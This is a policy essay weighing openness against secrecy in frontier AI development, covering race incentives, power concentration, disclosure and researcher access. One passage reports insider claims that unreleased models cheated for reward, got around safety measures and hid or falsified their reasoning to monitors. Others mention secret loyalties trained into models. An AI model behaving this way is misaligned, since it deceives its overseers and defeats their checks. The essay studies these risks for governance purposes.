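OpenAI made openness part of its brand when it began in 2015. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have far more of it than everyone else. The Future of Life Institute's *should ai be open*, an essay from that December, opposed the idea because the least careful person able to use a public design would determine how soon it was used. In the essay's example, Dr. Good's team discovers how to build a superintelligent machine and puts its findings on the internet, but holds off until it has done the safety testing. Dr. Amoral downloads the findings and switches the machine on.

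The philosopher Nick Bostrom found some truth in both positions in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and a lucky discovery can't put one of them far ahead. Bostrom thought a single company was more likely to make a decisive breakthrough than to acquire most of the world's computing power. Secrecy can therefore let a company gain power far out of proportion to its size.

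But openness can also favour small groups. Suppose a powerful system requires two new ideas, and a group with ten times as many researchers is ten times as likely to find each. If every group must find both ideas itself, the large group is about 100 times as likely to succeed as the small one. If one idea is already public, the large group is only ten times as likely to succeed. Bostrom expected this effect to matter when computing power is plentiful and the last missing piece is an idea. Those conditions don't hold for the largest training runs today, but they could become more likely if training gets cheaper.

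Bostrom also saw a danger in spreading power too widely. If many independent groups have very powerful AI, and some weapon is much easier to make than to defend against, one of them will probably use it eventually. He judged that, for someone mainly concerned with avoiding human extinction, openness probably made the political problem worse overall.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do these people's work could remove this obstacle. The danger is greatest if a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems, or if someone trains a secret loyalty into a model that others then rely on. Strictly compartmentalizing information could make a secret loyalty harder to discover, because few employees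 would see enough of the training process to notice it. But weak security would let an intruder tamper with the model, so the report also recommends strong security. To prevent exclusive access, it proposes letting several independent institutions use the most capable systems, which a company can do without revealing how it trained them.

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes how a secret project might go wrong. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to hide it for months while using it to build better ones. A few dozen people would judge whether the system could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo expects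 the company to tell the president early. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already supported it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

His historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding. Stalin learned more about it than Congress did. This is only one case, but it shows that security can fail to keep information from a foreign rival while still keeping it from a project's overseers.

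A reader of the forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that publicity wouldn't spread the power, because whoever decides the system's goals would still hold it, and if the company told the government, the power would pass to the president. This is a good objection to the idea that disclosure would be enough, but a legislature or court can't restrain a project it has never heard of, so any other check still depends on disclosure.

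It is less clear how much secrecy adds to concentration today. An essay from about 2024 by Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned that closed development was leaving customers dependent on a few suppliers, and that licensing rules proposed in the name of safety would favour the same firms. Since then, customers have had more choice than the essay suggests, because open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute mattered far more than secret methods in the best models, so the price of chips probably concentrates power more than secrecy does. Neither finding covers the models that companies keep to themselves.

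### What outsiders cannot check

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than anything they have released, and have struggled to contain or control these models in tests (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, November 2026). Reinforcement learning has made the models better at cheating to get a higher score, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

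Some of these sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. Because the sources are anonymous and the tests are secret, nobody outside the companies can judge how serious the failures were or who is right about what to do. The reporting is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but much weaker evidence that the models are as dangerous as they fear.

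Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from most attackers, but also from customers and independent testers who might find faults. The company would still use the models, perhaps for its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Designers of computer systems have long relied on secrecy to protect them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) begin *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* with Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. But they object that designers who count on secrecy get a false sense of security and don't hear from the outsiders who would have found their mistakes.

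NIST, the American standards agency, requires entrants in its cryptography competitions to publish complete descriptions. Researchers broke one leading candidate, SIKE, in 2022, before NIST adopted it. If the inventors had kept the design secret and sold it to banks, an attacker might have found the weakness first.

Bostrom gives a reason to think that outsiders would help more with safety than with making AI more capable. A developer soon finds out if a model can't do a task, but can believe for a long time that an unsafe model is safe. Optimism therefore distorts judgements about safety more than judgements about capability, and people with no stake in the product can correct those judgements.

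But the lesson from cryptography applies only to part of what AI companies hide. Kerckhoffs still wanted to keep the key secret. A flawed cipher endangers its users, so revealing the flaw helps them, but a recipe for cheap training may be dangerous because it works, and publishing it would let everyone use it as well as criticise it. The cryptographers' experience is a strong argument for letting outsiders examine a model's behaviour and safeguards, but a weak one for publishing efficiency secrets.

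Hall and colleagues recognise some of these differences. They write that fears of AI threatening human existence have no counterpart in security, and that people may game the measures a developer uses to train or judge a model if those measures are published. Another of their examples shows that publication can be irreversible. Netflix and others removed names from personal data and posted it online, and researchers showed that they could still identify people in it. The field learned that such anonymisation is unreliable, but nobody could take the data back.

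### Whether a secure lead speeds up the race

Better security makes a lead last longer, which raises the reward for being first. Suppose a new capability is worth $1 billion to its developer for every month before rivals match it, and nothing to anyone who comes second. If the methods leak after three months, being first is worth $3 billion. If they stay secret for a year, it is worth $12 billion. Suppose also that a developer can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping safety tests. Those 10 percentage points are worth $300 million if secrets last three months and $1.2 billion if they last a year. A developer that expected the resulting accidents to cost it $500 million would run the tests if secrets lasted three months but skip them if secrets lasted a year.

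The counter-argument is that a developer with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six more months of work on control after it is otherwise finished. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. The risk grows with the number of rivals. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three rivals and 64% with 20.

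Both arguments can be right, at different stages. When several developers are closely matched, the prospect of keeping a secret for a long time encourages them to rush. Once one is clearly ahead, security lets it take more care, unless its rivals sabotage it, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect. A government that helped every leading company tighten its security today would therefore do so when the incentive to rush is strongest.

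Kokotajlo doubts either effect is large. He used to oppose openness because he feared it would intensify the race, but he now thinks rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever anyone announces. If so, better security would do little to speed them up, and a careful leader would still benefit from being more secure. The example above assumes that developers still have something to sacrifice for speed. The worries Axios reported suggest they do, since OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases and could presumably drop them.

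There is some evidence that a leader will slow down voluntarily. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. He also called for legal guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

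The six-week delay is about two thirds of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Anthropic's best public model when Moonshot released its weights. The real sacrifice is harder to judge, because Anthropic has stronger unreleased models and its closest rival is OpenAI. The delay shows that a leading company will give up some weeks, but not that a company with a year's lead would spend most of it on safety. Amodei's call for legislation suggests that he doesn't want to rely on voluntary restraint.

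### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a fix exists, whether publication helps someone find it, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

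Publishing software flaws is often better than keeping them secret. Suppose attackers would find a browser flaw on their own after 60 days, and the developer needs 14 days to write and distribute a fix. If a researcher publishes the flaw immediately, attackers have 14 days to exploit it. If the researcher says nothing, users are safe for 60 days, then exposed until somebody notices the attacks and for another 14 days while the developer prepares and distributes the fix. Security researchers usually avoid both outcomes by telling the developer privately and publishing later, so most users have the fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

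A nuclear weapon design is near the other extreme. Publishing it would help a state that had the materials but lacked the design, and would give that state's potential victims almost no protection. Pathogens are in between. Knowledge of a new one might help scientists develop a vaccine, but making and distributing doses for billions of people takes much longer than sending out a software update.

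Unlike software flaws, AI capabilities often exploit weaknesses that no single party can fix. If a new method makes a dangerous model much cheaper to train, hospitals, power companies and suppliers of synthetic DNA would each have to strengthen their own defences. Some weaknesses are human, such as trusting a faked voice on the telephone, and can't be fixed with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers not to assume that computer security's lessons about disclosure apply to them.

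The answer also differs between AI methods. Compute-poor states with competent engineers could use an efficiency secret that they might not rediscover on their own, and publishing it would give defenders only the general benefit of cheaper AI. A scaffold for finding software flaws is closer to an ordinary security discovery, because defenders can use it to find and fix the flaws. Its inventor could give it to the developers of widely used software first and to everyone else a few months later. The case for publishing is clearest for training data filters, because they are of little use to attackers.

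### Disclosing capabilities but not recipes

A company can tell outsiders what its models can do and why it considers them safe without explaining how it trained them. Kokotajlo wants companies to promise that once their internal models reach certain scores, they will publish their best internal results on every important ability. They would also publish a safety case (a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm) and let employees criticise it publicly without asking permission. He estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into examining the safety case and the models.

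Publishing a company's results would show rivals what is possible. Kokotajlo thinks this would do little harm, because China would probably find out by spying anyway and arguments about safety don't help anyone build a model faster. The spying argument is the weaker of the two, because competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reasoning models worked, and some might have started later without it. Rivals learn less from a higher score on a familiar test than from a new kind of ability, so a company could publish most results immediately and report the surprising ones confidentially.

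Reporting only to a government reveals much less to rivals, as long as the government keeps the reports secure. But the government might itself misuse the system. Bostrom observes that openness about capabilities would help a government see exactly when to take over a project. Sending the same reports to a legislative committee and to independent auditors would make it harder for a president and a company to act together unobserved.

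In either version the company keeps control of the model, so power stays concentrated, though it becomes harder to abuse in secret. Outsiders can examine only the evidence the company supplies, unless auditors are allowed to run their own tests. The incentive to race remains, and public scores could strengthen it by showing developers how far behind they are.

### Publishing safety methods but not capability methods

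Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition is hard to meet. RLHF, for example, made models better at doing what people want and also far easier to sell. A method for catching agents that cheat during reinforcement learning makes the agents safer, but publishing it would also help rivals build better agents.

Asking what a careless developer would do with a method would help companies decide whether to publish it. A data filter or a test for hidden loyalties would make even a careless developer's model somewhat safer, while a better way to score long tasks would probably just make it more capable. Companies could promptly publish methods that improve safety and share those that mainly add capability with safety researchers elsewhere under a confidentiality agreement.

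Publishing safeguards does nothing about concentrated power. It slightly weakens the pressure to cut corners, since rivals lose less time adopting a safeguard they can copy. Outside researchers can test a published safeguard on open-weight models and find its weaknesses, but they can't tell whether the company applied it properly to its own secret model.

### Access for vetted researchers

Kokotajlo also proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally. They could study the models' behaviour without seeing the weights or the recipe.

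Rivals could gain training data. If each researcher drew a million tokens a day, together they would receive 10 billion, enough to be very useful for distillation. But if one researcher in 1,000 secretly passed everything on, a rival would get 10 million tokens a day and need almost three years to collect 10 billion. Limits on each account would therefore contain most of the leakage, as long as the company could stop large groups of researchers from cooperating with a rival. A single dishonest researcher could also do real damage by misusing a model that is very good at hacking, so access to such a model would have to be much narrower.

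Access on this scale would restore more scrutiny than publishing safety methods would, provided researchers also got the company's best elicitation techniques. It matters a great deal who chooses the researchers, because a company that picks its own critics can drop the most troublesome ones. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many AI products discourage looking for flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to leave out parts of their findings. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, with a right to publish after the company has had time to fix a problem.

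Researchers would still miss some faults. A researcher who sees a model cheat may not be able to tell whether the company's scoring rules taught it to, because finding out would require access to the training tasks. A few inspectors could examine these tasks on the company's premises, but this would increase the number of people who could leak them.

Research access doesn't stop the company's leaders from using the model in ways that nobody else can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal goes further on this point by letting courts, legislatures and other institutions use comparable systems for their own work, but neither arrangement makes it less profitable to be first.

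### Sharing the gains

Bostrom suggests dealing with that incentive directly. Developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed if they expect to benefit even when another developer wins. They could own shares in one another, form joint ventures or pledge to develop advanced AI for the common good, all without having to reveal their methods.

Pledges are easy to break, as OpenAI's history shows. In February 2023, according to Chatham House, the company said its original thinking about openness had been wrong. Bostrom had warned in 2017 that a policy of openness can't serve as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI if the developer can reverse it later. Shares given to a rival are harder to take back, because the rival owns them. This would help between American companies, if competition authorities allowed it, but the United States and China would need some other way to assure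 each other that the loser would still get a share of the benefits.
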